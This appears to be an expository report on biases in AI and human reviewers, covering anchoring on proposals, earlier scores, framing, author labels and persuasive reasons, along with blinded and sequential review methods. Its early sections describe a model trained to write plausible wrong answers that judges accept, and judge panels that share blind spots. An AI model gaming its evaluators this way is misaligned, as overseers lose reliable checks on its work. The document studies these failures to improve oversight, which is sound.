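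The judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell to 1.2% when it had to write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing that with the proposed one. It could still see the proposal throughout, but could accept it only if the two answers matched. When Zhou hid the proposal and compared the answers afterwards, the judge accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones. Hiding the proposal therefore added little once the judge had to write its own answer first.

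The wrong answers were unusually persuasive because Zhou had trained a model to write answers the judge would accept. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every problem, graded them itself, and learned to write more like the ones it had accepted. It had to use a short format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy at about 20%. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94% without changing that accuracy. Wrong answers written after training tended to be shorter than earlier ones, with a tidy layout and faulty arithmetic.

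Training made a lenient judge worse, but it didn't create the problem. Even before training, the judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers.

### The most an independent judge can get wrong

Suppose a judge works out its own answer without any influence from the proposal, and accepts the proposal only if the two match. If the proposal is wrong, a match means that the judge has made the same mistake. That can't happen more often than the judge makes mistakes of any kind, so

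false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy

An independent judge with an accuracy of 0.93 would accept at most 70 out of 1,000 wrong answers, and usually far fewer, because two people or programs that get a sum wrong rarely arrive at the same number. The judge that wrote its own answer first accepted 12 in 1,000. The judge that Zhou only told to solve the problem accepted 719 in 1,000, so the proposals must have influenced its verdicts.

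Strictly, the formula should use the judge's accuracy on the problems where the proposal is wrong, and those problems may be harder than average. This makes little difference here, because an independent judge would have to get at least 72% of them wrong to accept so many wrong answers, and this judge got 97% right when it had to write its answer first.

A developer can run the same test on any judge if the task has known answers. The test requires only the judge's accuracy when it solves the problems itself and the share of deliberately wrong answers it accepts. But passing proves little. A judge that solves only 30% of the problems has a limit of 0.70, so it could copy most of the answers it is shown and still pass.

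Zhou calls this excess "anchoring" and uses it to estimate how much information from the proposal leaked into the judge's own answer. The estimate is at least 2 × (0.719 − 0.07)², which is 0.84 in natural units, or about 1.2 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zhou acknowledges that the estimate assumes the judge solved each problem before comparing its answer with the proposal.

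The judge may never have solved the problems. Zhou's standard judge could reply with only two scores and an explanation, in at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room to work through a problem. A judge that skips the calculation and relies on how the answer looks shows something closer to automation bias than to anchoring. The test detects both but can't distinguish them. The remedy also replaced a score with a match and may have given the judge more room to work, so some of the improvement could come from these changes rather than from protecting the judge's answer against the proposal.

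The 71.9% and 1.2% figures come from a sample of only 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. Other results are similar. A judge from Meta's Llama family accepted 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to write its own answer first. Zhou also repeated the training with a Gemma model from Google. In the two runs where that model had learned to win approval and a Qwen judge checked the results, the judge accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it saw them, and 1% or less when it solved the problems without seeing them.

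Writing its own answer first helps a judge only if it can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming tasks, where a judge picked a program it approved of from 16 attempts. Zhou measured how far the judge's approval rate for the chosen programs exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. Writing a solution first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

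How much a judge overstates the quality of work also depends on how often the author is right. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. In the main experiment that limit was 79 points, and after training the judge overstated accuracy by 74. When the same author model could reason before answering, it got 84% right and the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 points. A judge is therefore most likely to mislead people when the author is weakest, which is also when they most need a check.

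### Three judges with the same blind spot

Adding judges from different companies screened out few additional wrong answers in Zhou's test. Zhou had Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B judge the trained model's answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. The panel passed 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 57% for Llama alone, the strictest of the three.

Part of the explanation is that all three judges were lenient, accepting 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have passed 47% (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The other 8 percentage points came from overlap in their mistakes, since all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes had been independent.

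The overlap in the judges' mistakes is easier to see in the answers the model wrote before training. The three judges accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer 24% of the time, but they did so 44% of the time.

Zhou argues that the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. But because they all respond to plausibility, all three accept 73% of the plausible wrong answers and almost none of the others, or 36.5% overall. If the author learns to write only plausible wrong answers, all three judges will accept 73% of them.

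A majority vote has the same weakness. Under Zhou's assumptions, making an answer more plausible can only raise its chance of passing with any voting rule that never counts an extra approval against it. A stricter panel can lower the pass rate, but the most plausible mistakes will still pass.

The training results fit this account. When Zhou rewarded a model for satisfying all three judges at once, the share of its wrong answers that the panel passed rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%, so the model had evidently learned something more general than the quirks of the three judges.

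These models are small and well behind current ones, and a stronger judge might solve a school problem correctly while reading it. But size alone helped only modestly. A judge with 14 billion parameters still accepted 77% of the answers that had fooled the smaller Qwen. A stronger judge is probably more at risk on harder problems that it could solve with effort but not at a glance.

### A low score in the record

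A judge may also see an earlier judge's score, for example when a system sends work back for revision and keeps the old score in its record. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how such scores affect eight models, using 20 fairly good texts, including summaries and creative writing. The models rated each text from 0 to 5, and a rating of at least 4 counted as acceptance.

In one condition, the judge saw the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, the same text came with a record that labeled it a revision and listed the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random from the range below 4, so it was unrelated to the text.

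The study collected 185,271 valid judgments across all conditions, and seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when the record was present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its ratings the most, by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1 lowered its ratings by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters lowered its ratings by only 0.03 points, and one with 8 billion showed no detectable effect. The large number of judgments makes these averages precise for the 20 texts, but other texts could give different results.

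Collins's objection to calling trust a bias also has some merit here. Nobody told the judges that the scores were random, and a genuine score of 2 from an earlier judge would be a reason to look for faults. But a judge that treated the score as evidence should mark a text down more after a 1 than after a 3.9. GPT-4.1's average rating of one piece of creative writing fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 after it saw an earlier score, and the size of that score made almost no difference. But its rating of a summary rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score.

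The score may not be the only cause. Just calling the creative piece a revision lowered its average to 4.8, and the full record added both an attempt number and a score. The researchers didn't test a record with an irrelevant number in place of the score, which would have helped separate these effects.

Researchers tried two common remedies on the summary. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to analyse the text step by step, taking each criterion separately. In the other, they warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and anything else about revisions.

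| Instruction | Rating without the record | Rating with the record | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither the warning nor step-by-step analysis reduced the total shift. Both raised the rating that the summary received without the record, while step-by-step analysis barely changed the rating with the record. With the warning, GPT-4.1's rating no longer depended on which low score it saw, and the average stayed just above the acceptance threshold. But such a warning can still leave most of the penalty for having a record at all.

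Hiding the earlier label from the reviewer worked better on real company data. A messaging company had to classify campaigns as complying with its rules, drifting away from them or containing prohibited content, and people had labelled the correct category for each. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 cases that an earlier AI classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when the record included the wrong label.

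In another 219 cases the classifier had been right, so the researchers supplied a false label instead. This lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the false label was present. With step-by-step analysis, accuracy still fell from 68.0% to 62.6%. A developer would therefore have to test a warning on the task in question before relying on it, and deleting an irrelevant score from the record is simpler.

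### Authors, stakes and earlier verdicts

Scores aren't the only context that can affect a judge. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of computer code had a security flaw. They kept the code the same and changed one sentence or phrase in the request, with a reassuring version and an alarming version of each:

- The author was either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer.
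- The request mentioned either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from missing a flaw.
- An automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable.

The table shows how much the alarming version raised the share of flawed code each model caught, in percentage points. It covers 435 flawed samples written in C or C++. A negative number means the model caught more flaws with the reassuring version.

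| Model | Author | Stakes | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 17.6 | 35.0 | 40.9 |
| LLaMA 4 | 12.6 | 36.3 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 21.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| Mistral 3 | 23.5 | 29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | 21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | 13.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 19.9 | 4.3 |

On the researchers' summary measure, which also covers alternative wordings, susceptibility averaged 33.2% for the framing of the task, 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for the author. Claude's figure for the author is tiny because two opposite reactions largely cancel out. It caught 12 flaws only when the proposal was attributed to the junior developer, and 15 others only when it was attributed to the security engineer.

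The two versions mention different consequences, so the effect of the stakes isn't strictly a framing effect. A reviewer who hears that a missed flaw could cause a security breach has a reason to flag doubtful code. But that warning barely changed the results compared with a neutral request. Most of the difference came from the reassuring version, in which a single sentence about keeping work moving reduced the share of flaws the models caught by 25 points on average.

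None of the three changes made the models much better at telling flawed code from safe code. When the models flagged more of the flawed samples, they also flagged more of the repaired versions. In the experiment with different authors, between 49% and 55% of their flags were correct. Half of the samples were flawed, so flags placed at random would be correct about 50% of the time.

This weakness limits what the results can show about bias. A judge that can hardly tell good code from bad has good reason to follow an earlier verdict, just as a reviewer who knows little should give more weight to advice. Shahriar and colleagues also capped each explanation at ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning. The author's supposed identity affected judgments about twice as much for flaws that require following a program's logic as for flaws with a recognisable pattern, which again suggests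 that context matters most when the judge is unsure.

A judge's instructions can affect its verdict as much as anything about the proposal. In Zhou's programming experiment, a Llama judge chose programs from the same pool under a strict instruction and a lenient one. Under the strict instruction, the share of its chosen programs that it approved was 11 percentage points lower than the share that passed the hidden tests. Under the lenient instruction, it was 72 points higher.

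Some newer models seem to ignore information they know is arbitrary. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested six model set-ups. In one experiment, a model estimated a quantity after seeing a number that supposedly came from a random-number generator. The number was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. On a scale where 0 means no influence and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the numbers, the older Qwen3-8B scored 0.95. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed only a small influence. The evidence for GPT-6.1 Sol is weak because screening suggested it already knew too many of the answers.

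In another experiment, models were asked which of two options would be better for someone. One option was labelled as the current arrangement or as the default on a form, and the models were told that the label was random. Jhang could not confirm any effect of these labels. But every model moved by more than 5 percentage points towards an option that an independent adviser had recommended after reviewing the person's circumstances.

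That is roughly how a sensible reviewer should behave. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when a plan presents an arbitrary default as though there were a good reason for it, because the models knew where the labels came from.

Jhang also tried asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. This reduced the influence of the random number on Qwen3-8B from 0.95 to 0.34, but raised it on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 0.04 to 0.20. The five guesses aren't independent, because the model writes them in a single reply, where the random number and the earlier guesses can influence each new one.

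### When there is no single right answer

Zhou's limit depends on comparing two answers that either match or don't, which is rarely possible with plans. Suppose ten repairers would suit the television owner. If the judge picks one and accepts only a plan that uses the same one, it will reject most good plans, because they use one of the other nine.

Programming is closer to planning than school mathematics is, because two correct programs can look quite different. In the programming experiment, the judge therefore had to write its own solution and then score the other one. Writing its own solution first helped the larger judges, but much less than it did on school mathematics. Presumably, a proposal's plausibility can influence the judge again when it has to decide whether a different solution is just as good.

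Zhou suggests two substitutes for the match, committed rubrics and executable tests, but leaves both for future work. To use a rubric, the judge would write a list of criteria from the user's request before reading the plan, then check the plan against each one. For the television, the criteria might be that the repairer must be able to come at six, must work on Sony sets and should charge a competitive price. A plan that picked the nearest authorised shop without looking at prices would fail the last criterion, even if it included excellent reasons for choosing that shop.

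A rubric offers weaker protection than a match. A plan with one serious flaw will pass if the rubric doesn't cover the flaw or the judge misses it when checking. If the rubric covers 80% of serious flaws and the judge catches 90% of those, the judge will catch 72% of the flawed plans and accept the other 28%. Writing the rubric before seeing the plan stops the plan from shaping the criteria, but the judge may still fail to think of some criteria. AI reviewers' trouble with omissions suggests that these missing criteria could be the larger source of error.

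An executable test checks what a plan does instead of how it reads. In the currency experiment by He and colleagues, a reviewer could have run the plan on a dummy account and checked both balances, which would have made the missing sale obvious however thorough the plan looked. The reviewer would still have to decide in advance that both trades should appear, and some steps, such as emailing a customer, are hard to rehearse. The tests can also be wrong, as Chen and colleagues found when AI models wrote tests for programs.

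Some parts of a plan may still have a single right answer, such as the total cost or the finishing date. A judge can calculate these before reading the agent's figures, and the two should match. For other parts, the judge could treat a difference as a reason to look closer rather than to reject the plan. If the judge would have chosen the cheapest repairer and the plan chose the nearest, it could ask which one the owner would prefer.

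### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals are a good test of this kind of judgment because, like plans, they set out a goal and a method and have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same proposals as people who work on AI safety.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each in response to a question such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher scored one proposal at least 2 points higher than the other and felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices.

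The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and almost all the others were close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking means little. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, but the other models tested this way didn't improve consistently. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

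Some of the models' errors came from how the researchers presented the choice. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers averaged over both orders when they calculated accuracy, but this correction isn't possible when a judge sees a pair only once.

The question behind a proposal also misled the models. The researchers gave people and models the same scoring guide, with instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications relied mainly on that question. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. This is the most direct evidence that a stated goal can steer an AI reviewer despite contrary instructions, but it comes from only 18 pairs of proposals.

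Fable 5's results fit the same pattern. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall agreement was 60%, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question, which is below chance. In those pairs, it seems to have often preferred the proposal that answered the question more directly, while the researchers preferred the other.

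A judge needs to know what the user asked for, because a good plan usually fits the request. But the judge may be misled if the goal it sees is the agent's own version of the request, such as "find the nearest authorised repairer". Showing the judge the user's original words, without the agent's summary, would avoid this particular problem.

Experts often disagree about research, which seriously limits *TASTE* as a test of judgment. Before the discussions, a second researcher agreed with the first only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web. No one carried out the proposed projects, so the preferred proposals might not have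 led to better research.

Models do much better when they can try out their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, another AI agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments to match the best human expert on each problem, although the estimate is uncertain (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). TasteVal and TASTE differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one difference is that a model in TasteVal could find out that an idea had failed, while a judge in TASTE had to choose from the text alone.

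## Blinded review: hiding the author, the reasons or the recommendation

An organisation can hide three things from someone reviewing a plan: who wrote it, the author's reasons, and which plan the author recommends if there are several. Hiding each one guards against a different bias.

- Hiding the author prevents a reviewer from approving or rejecting a plan because an AI wrote it, so it can remove both excessive trust in AI and excessive distrust.
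- Hiding the reasons prevents a persuasive argument from winning approval for a weak plan.
- Hiding the recommendation removes the default. If an agent lists three repairers without marking its favourite, the television owner can't just accept its choice.

Hiding the author, the reasons or the recommendation doesn't change the plan's goal, criteria or options. A television owner given a list of authorised repairers will still choose an authorised one, and will probably compare them on whatever details the list gives, even without knowing who made it.

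Hiding the author works only if the plan could have come from more than one author. Someone who has just asked an agent for a plan knows who wrote it. A company comparing plans from several AI models, or from its staff and an AI, can remove the names. Some hospitals have done this with cancer treatment plans.

### Radiotherapy plans without an author

A radiotherapy plan sets the angles, shapes and strengths of the radiation beams to give the tumour the prescribed dose and nearby organs as little as possible. Chris McIntosh, Thomas Purdie and colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto compared plans made by specialist staff with plans made by a machine-learning program, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. According to the hospital network's announcement, UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the program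 inferred a treatment for each new prostate cancer patient from the most similar cases among 99 earlier patients. An oncologist then chose between the program's plan and a human one without knowing which was which.

The study had two phases with 50 patients each. In the first phase, the patients had already had their treatment, so the choice had no consequences. In the second, the patients were about to start treatment and would receive the chosen plan. Ridley, in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, gives the results for each phase:

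| | Patients already treated | Patients awaiting treatment | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine plan acceptable | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Machine plan chosen | 83% | 61% | 72% |

The overall preference of 72% therefore averages two quite different results. Hospital Healthcare reports that the drop from 83% to 61% is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but with about 50 patients in each phase, its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 39 percentage points.

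The researchers concluded that this drop came mainly from a change in the physicians' perception and preference. In an interview for *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), Purdie says that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians went back to the kind they had used in the past. Automation bias can't explain the drop, because the physicians became less likely to choose the machine's plan. Open distrust of AI can't fully explain it either, since nobody had told them which plan the machine had made.

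Hiding the author does not remove a preference for familiar plans, because the oncologist can recognise a familiar plan from its contents. The preference may also be reasonable, since a doctor who has seen how hundreds of patients fared after one kind of treatment knows something that comparing two dose maps would not show.

But the drop also occurred when the machine's plan was better. UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022) summarises a talk by Alejandro Berlin, another of the researchers, who said the machine's plan was superior in about 80% of cases in both phases. Oncologists chose these superior plans 92% of the time in the first phase and 71% in the second. That decline accounts for about 17 of the 22 percentage points by which the machine's overall share fell. Berlin describes the change as misjudgment, though an oncologist choosing for a real patient may care about something the measure of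 superiority didn't include.

According to Berlin, the oncologists also tended to think that the plan they had chosen was the human one, even when it was the machine's. Distrust of AI could therefore have affected their choices despite the blinding, if they rejected plans that they suspected a machine had made. Such suspicions might matter more when a patient's treatment depends on the choice.

Another possible explanation is that the human plans improved. Berlin's slides for an earlier talk, *RadOnc & AI methods in the real-world* (2020), label the human plans "v1.0" in the first phase and "v2.0" in the second, but label the machine's plans "v2.0" in both. If the staff had improved their planning between phases, the machine's plans would have been preferred less often even if the oncologists' judgment hadn't changed. But the slides don't explain the labels, and Berlin's later statement that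 the machine's plan was superior equally often in both phases counts against this explanation.

The two phases also involved different patients and different numbers of oncologists, seven in the first and nine in the second. A better test of how the stakes affect judgment would be to give the same pair of plans to the oncologist treating the patient and to a colleague whose choice wouldn't affect the treatment.

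After the study, the hospital began using the program for most of its prostate cancer patients. Berlin reported that oncologists had chosen the machine's plan for about 80% of the more than 100 further patients who had been through the process. That would fit Purdie's explanation, since the machine's plans would have become familiar too. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from a company that licenses the technology.

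### Oncologists with different criteria

Individual oncologists can disagree a great deal about the same unlabelled plans. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, Kneepkens, Bakx and colleagues (2022) asked four oncologists at a Dutch hospital to compare three plans for each of 20 breast cancer patients. Staff had made one plan, and two AI models had made one each. All four oncologists accepted 18 of the 20 manual plans, 18 of the plans from one model and 19 from the other.

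The oncologists slightly preferred the manual plans, which had an average rank of 1.4, compared with 1.6 and 1.7 for the AI plans (1 is the best rank). One oncologist never preferred an AI plan to the manual one, while two others did so fairly often. Hiding the author can't settle this disagreement, because they differed on what makes a plan good. The two who often preferred AI plans praised how well the full prescribed dose covered the target, while the one who never did looked at the area that received at least 95% of the dose.

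A smaller blinded comparison, *Can knowledge based treatment planning of VMAT for post-mastectomy locoregional radiotherapy*, found a similar split. Across 13 patients, one consultant preferred the manual plan for seven and the plan from a model trained on past plans for five, while the other preferred the manual plan for five and the model's for seven. If reviewers differ this much, replacing a few of them between the two phases in Toronto could have noticeably changed the result.

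The Dutch comparison also shows that hiding a plan's author from reviewers leaves much of the framing in place. All three plans for a patient used the same prescribed dose and started from the same arrangement of beams. An oncologist could reject all three, but comparing them wouldn't show whether another arrangement would have been better.

The Toronto hospital later tested machine-made plans for brain tumours, again on real patients (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024, *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning*). Oncologists usually chose between one machine plan and two manual ones. They chose the machine's plan for 36.1% of the 61 patients, close to the 34.5% expected from random choice. They showed no sign of avoiding machine plans, but the study had no simulated phase, so it can't show whether they would have chosen more of them if the choice hadn't affected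 a patient's treatment.

To hide who made each plan, the researchers removed the beam angles and planning settings. Even so, 28 of the oncologists' 58 guesses about which plan was the machine's were correct. Tsang and colleagues treat this as possible luck (p = 0.084), but their test seems to allow for uncertainty in the chance rate. If that rate is fixed at 34.5%, a result this unusual would occur only about 4% of the time, so some oncologists could probably recognise the machine's work.

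### The same text with a different author

AI reviewers can also react to a supposed author, as they did when a request named a junior or senior programmer. Germani and Spitale (2025) measured this on a much larger scale in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. They had four models, all now outdated, write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with different supposed authors, such as "a person", "a person from China" or a language model.

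When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to a language model changed each model's average by less than 1 percentage point, lowering it for three models and raising it for OpenAI's o3-mini. For these models, hiding that an AI had written the text would have made almost no difference.

Nationality mattered far more. When the author was "a person from China", the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner lowered its ratings by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. On those topics, xAI's Grok 2 lowered its ratings by 14 points and o3-mini by 3. The French model Mistral lowered its ratings by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

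The models' explanations suggest why. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% from "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of publicly funded healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", explaining that the statement didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale infer that the models were judging whether a statement fitted the views they expected of its author.

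If so, the label changed the question the models were answering, which is different from making them distrust the author. The statements were also mostly opinions with no correct rating, so the effect on a plan could be quite different. Still, if an AI reviewer learns that the finance department wrote a plan to cut costs, it might judge whether the plan is typical of a finance department instead of whether it would work. Removing the name from the reviewer's instructions is easy, and it loses nothing if the name is irrelevant.

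### Recommendations with and without reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises. The experiment tested how seeing an AI's recommendation, alone or with its reasons, affects reviewers. 72 experts and 156 students and recent graduates screened 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on health equity, deciding whether each should go on to the next round.

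MIT Solve has five criteria. Three are mostly factual: whether the entry has reached the prototype stage, addresses the competition's question and uses technology. The other two require judgment: whether the entry is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, assessed every entry on each criterion and wrote a rationale of about 200 words.

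The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no recommendation, GPT-4's verdicts alone, or its verdicts with reasons. The table gives the share of entries that the screeners passed.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Hidden | Shown without reasons | Shown with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a matter of judgment | 76% | 56% | 45% |

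Seeing the recommendation moved the screeners towards it in every row. Adding the reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on a matter of judgment (p = 0.006). Screeners can look up whether an entry has a prototype, but it is harder to check whether one deserves an outside reviewer's time, so the reasons have more room to persuade them there. The reasons swayed experts about as much as they swayed the students and graduates.

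Following the reasons more often is a bias only if the reasons are bad, so the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with outside judges' scores for the same entries. In their 2024 analysis, screeners who saw only the recommendation selected better entries than those who also saw the reasons. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that the reasons increased compliance without improving quality. Both versions suggest that the reasons mostly persuaded screeners instead of informing them.

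The greatest danger is that a good argument leads people to reject a good entry. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, discusses this in *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast from ESSEC Knowledge, part of a French business school. Experts gave high scores to some entries that GPT-4 recommended rejecting. Screeners overruled GPT-4 on these entries 80% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, but 40% when they also saw its reasons. GPT-4 recommended rejecting only 28 entries, so these percentages may depend on a few of them.

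The reasons also weren't a reliable account of how GPT-4 had reached its verdict. Lane and colleagues point out that the model produced both by the same process of generating plausible text. A reviewer who finds the reasons convincing learns that there is a case for rejection, but a model can often write an equally fluent case for the opposite decision.

The conditions made persuasion easier than it might be elsewhere. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each entry, which left little time to test an argument. The unaided group also had some AI help, because everyone could read an AI-written summary of the entry.

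### What a blinded reviewer loses

In the same experiment, screeners who saw GPT-4's verdicts without its reasons selected better entries than those who saw no verdicts. They followed some bad advice, but on average the recommendations contained useful information. Hiding a recommendation keeps reviewers from accepting it by default, but it also withholds any useful knowledge behind it.

An author's track record is useful in the same way. Suppose two agents disagree about whether a company's old database will work with new software. On similar questions, one agent has been right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. The odds that the more reliable agent is right are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1, so a reviewer who always sides with that agent will be right about 86% of the time when the two disagree. If the reviewer would be right 70% of the time from the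 answers alone, hiding which agent wrote which answer lowers accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the track record comes from similar work. An agent with an excellent record on databases may have no special skill at choosing a repairer, but the reviewer might trust it anyway. Hiding the author makes most sense when the record is irrelevant or unknown, or when reviewers would give it too much weight.

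Reasons can contain facts that the reviewer needs. If an agent passes over the nearest shop because it has no parts for the owner's television, an owner who never sees this reason may choose that shop. One solution is to show the facts and hide the argument. The owner would still see "The nearest shop has no parts for this model," which they can check with a phone call. Little is lost by hiding "The second shop offers the best overall experience," because it gives the owner nothing to check.

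### Releasing information in a fixed order

Forensic scientists have a method that delays information instead of withholding it permanently. A DNA analyst needs a suspect's profile to tell whether it matches a crime-scene sample. But the sample may be degraded or contain DNA from several people, so the analyst has to decide which faint signals are real. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may be more likely to accept the signals that match it.

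In 2008, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a procedure called sequential unmasking to prevent this. The analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample and records which genetic markers it contains. They then see the profiles of people whose DNA they would expect to find, such as the victim, and finally the suspect's profile. Because the analyst records each judgment before seeing the next profile, nobody can change the reading of the sample to fit the suspect without leaving a record of the change.

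Fingerprint examiners face the same problem. After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, the FBI wrongly matched an unclear fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that after the examiners noticed a real resemblance between the prints, they reasoned backwards from Mayfield's and began to see details in the unclear print that were present only in his. A later version of the procedure, which Itiel Dror and colleagues called linear sequential unmasking, lets examiners revise an earlier judgment but limits the revisions and requires a record of them.

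An organisation could review competing plans in a similar way:

1. The reviewer reads the user's original request and records what a good plan has to achieve.
2. The reviewer sees the plans in random order, without authors, reasons or a recommendation, then records which are acceptable and which is best.
3. The reviewer sees the reasons and records any change of mind, along with the fact that caused it.
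4. The reviewer sees the authors' track records and the recommendation, then makes a final decision.

Suppose the television owner picks the nearest shop at step 2, then switches at step 3 after reading that it has no parts. The record shows why the owner switched, and anyone can check whether the shop has the parts. If the owner switches at step 4 only because the agent recommended another shop, the record shows that too. That switch might still be sensible if the agent has chosen repairers well in the past. Over many reviews, an organisation could find out whether the changes at each step tend to improve decisions, and stop releasing information that makes them worse.

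The procedure takes longer than a single approval, so it suits a database move better than a television repair. It also works less well against a plan's framing than against the influence of a suspect's profile on a DNA analyst, who can interpret the crime-scene sample without seeing the profile. A reviewer has to see the options in a plan to judge it.

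## Making one's own plan before seeing the AI's

A reviewer has to read a plan to judge it, but they can work out what they would do themselves before they read it. For a large decision, own-plan-first review has five steps:

1. The reviewer and the agent get the same brief, in the words of whoever wants the work done.
2. The reviewer records a plan without seeing the agent's. It can be rough, but it should state the goal, the main steps, what could go wrong and how confident the reviewer is.
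3. The reviewer opens the agent's plan.
4. The reviewer lists the differences, including anything that appears in only one of the plans.
5. The reviewer decides what to do about each difference and writes down the reason.

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new system. The two plans might compare like this:

| | Reviewer's plan | Agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lose no customer records | Finish within two hours |
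| Check beforehand | Rehearse the move on a copy | Run a compatibility check |
| If the move fails | Switch back to the old database | Not mentioned |
| Customers | Not mentioned | Email a warning the day before |

A reviewer who saw only the agent's plan might have focused on whether two hours was realistic. With both plans side by side, they can see that the agent is aiming for speed and has no way to reverse the move if it fails. They can also see that their own plan leaves out warning the customers. The comparison won't reveal a step that both plans leave out.

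Psychologists have long used a version of this procedure in the laboratory. In the version that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes, a participant makes a prediction and rates their confidence, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. Researchers need the first answer to calculate weight of advice. Many experiments on advice therefore test people who have already committed to an answer, and may understate how much a plan influences people who see it straight away.

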